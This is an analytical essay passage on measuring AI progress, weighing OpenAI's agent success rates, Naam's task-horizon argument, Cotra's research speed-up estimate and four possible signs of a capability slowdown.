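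OpenAI's data come from real work its researchers delegated to agents. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46%, but success varied widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments to train and test models.

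Because success rates differ this much between tasks, a change in what researchers delegate can hide progress. If they delegated only monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to serve models (25%), a drop in monitoring's share from 60% to 40% would lower the overall success rate from 57% to 47%, even though the agents were as good as before.

Naam argues that AI performance on real work is far behind the benchmark trend and that the gap is growing. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about 9 minutes 80% of the time in Google's internal data, and tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

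Some of that gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' times. Naam accepts that specialists may be up to ten times as fast. If they are ten times as fast, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, two doublings take less than nine months, and a constant lag of that length would not be a slowdown.

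His claim about growth is therefore more important. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted by either the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. The published success rates partly support this. Fitted with METR's curve, they imply that the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October, while the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months over the same period.

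Those 80% figures are rough, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. But they are close to Naam's figure, and they show that progress can look fast or slow depending on the reliability required. The reason may be an uneven mix of tasks. If agents always failed a quarter of the tasks at every length, their overall success could never exceed 75%, so they would have no 80% horizon, however quickly they improved at the rest.

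### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's assessment. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and her post is not a reply to Naam. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
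2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more. Cotra's guess is about 10.

Anthropic employees reported a similar number in informal polls, saying their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But Cotra's result depends heavily on her starting estimate. With METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about 2.6 to 3.2. A starting estimate of 1.1 gives 1.3 to 1.4.

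Two other estimates are lower than 10. Kwa (2026) gives a personal opinion, which others at METR dispute. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their team's computing power. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, and output is proportional to headcount, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the twelvefold gain reported at Anthropic. The companies and the questions differ, and both figures rely on employees' impressions.

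Agents with short task horizons can still produce a large speed-up, because researchers can delegate many short tasks at once. Thirty tasks of 15 minutes add up to seven and a half hours of work. If agents complete 80% of them, they save a researcher up to six hours, minus the time spent explaining the tasks and checking the results. OpenAI's figures suggest that researchers work this way. Daily agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. METR likewise heard at Anthropic that the gains came mainly from assistance, not from agents doing research on their own.

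Naam's data are therefore good evidence against the claim that agents can already do days of research reliably without help, but weaker evidence that research has slowed. OpenAI's activity figures can't show that research has sped up, as TechRadar notes, because more code and more experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

### Signs of a general slowdown

Four signs would together make a strong case that general capability was slowing down. Each has an innocent explanation when it appears alone.

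| Sign | What else could cause it | Present in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A linked index of many tests rises more slowly | too many saturated or faulty tests; companies holding back models | no |
| Low scores persist on new private tests | tests selected because models fail them | no |
| Results stay flat in fields nobody trained for | a shortage of data in those fields | unclear |
| Results stay flat in real work | harder tasks delegated; slow adoption | no at 50% reliability; possibly at 80% |

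The linked index is the easiest to follow but is slow to show a change. If its pace of 14 points a year halved, the best ECI score would be 3.5 points below the trend after six months and 7 points below after a year. The three leading models were spread over 4 points in September, so a halving would take most of a year to stand out. A real slowdown would also have to appear in companies' internal scores, because the public index could flatten if companies delayed releases while their unreleased models kept improving. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow its work, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If companies slowed development itself, progress would really slow, but by choice rather than because the methods had reached a limit.

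On new private tests, the warning sign is a score that stays low through several generations of models, even after testers have fixed problems in the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the official or standard harness rose from below 1% to 81% in nine months, although developers may have trained models on similar games. ARC-AGI-4 will provide another check in 2027.

The third sign is the hardest to judge, since outsiders don't know what developers trained on. Claude Opus 5 gained much less on the little-known Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that some progress is confined to familiar kinds of task, but one comparison between two models can't establish a flat trend. Predictions of RNA structure haven't improved for years, but they come from specialised systems that had too few examples to learn from, so they aren't evidence of a slowdown in general capability.

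Results on real work come closest to a warning of a slowdown. Models still fail METR's tasks that call for judgement and Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work, but those failures don't show whether progress is slowing. The nearly flat 80% horizon at OpenAI does show a trend, though a short and uncertain one. Revenue, which Todd calls his favourite "benchmark", can't replace such data, because it can rise when more customers adopt a model that isn't improving. OpenAI could make its figures much more informative by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and giving the same tasks, with the same tools, to each new model.
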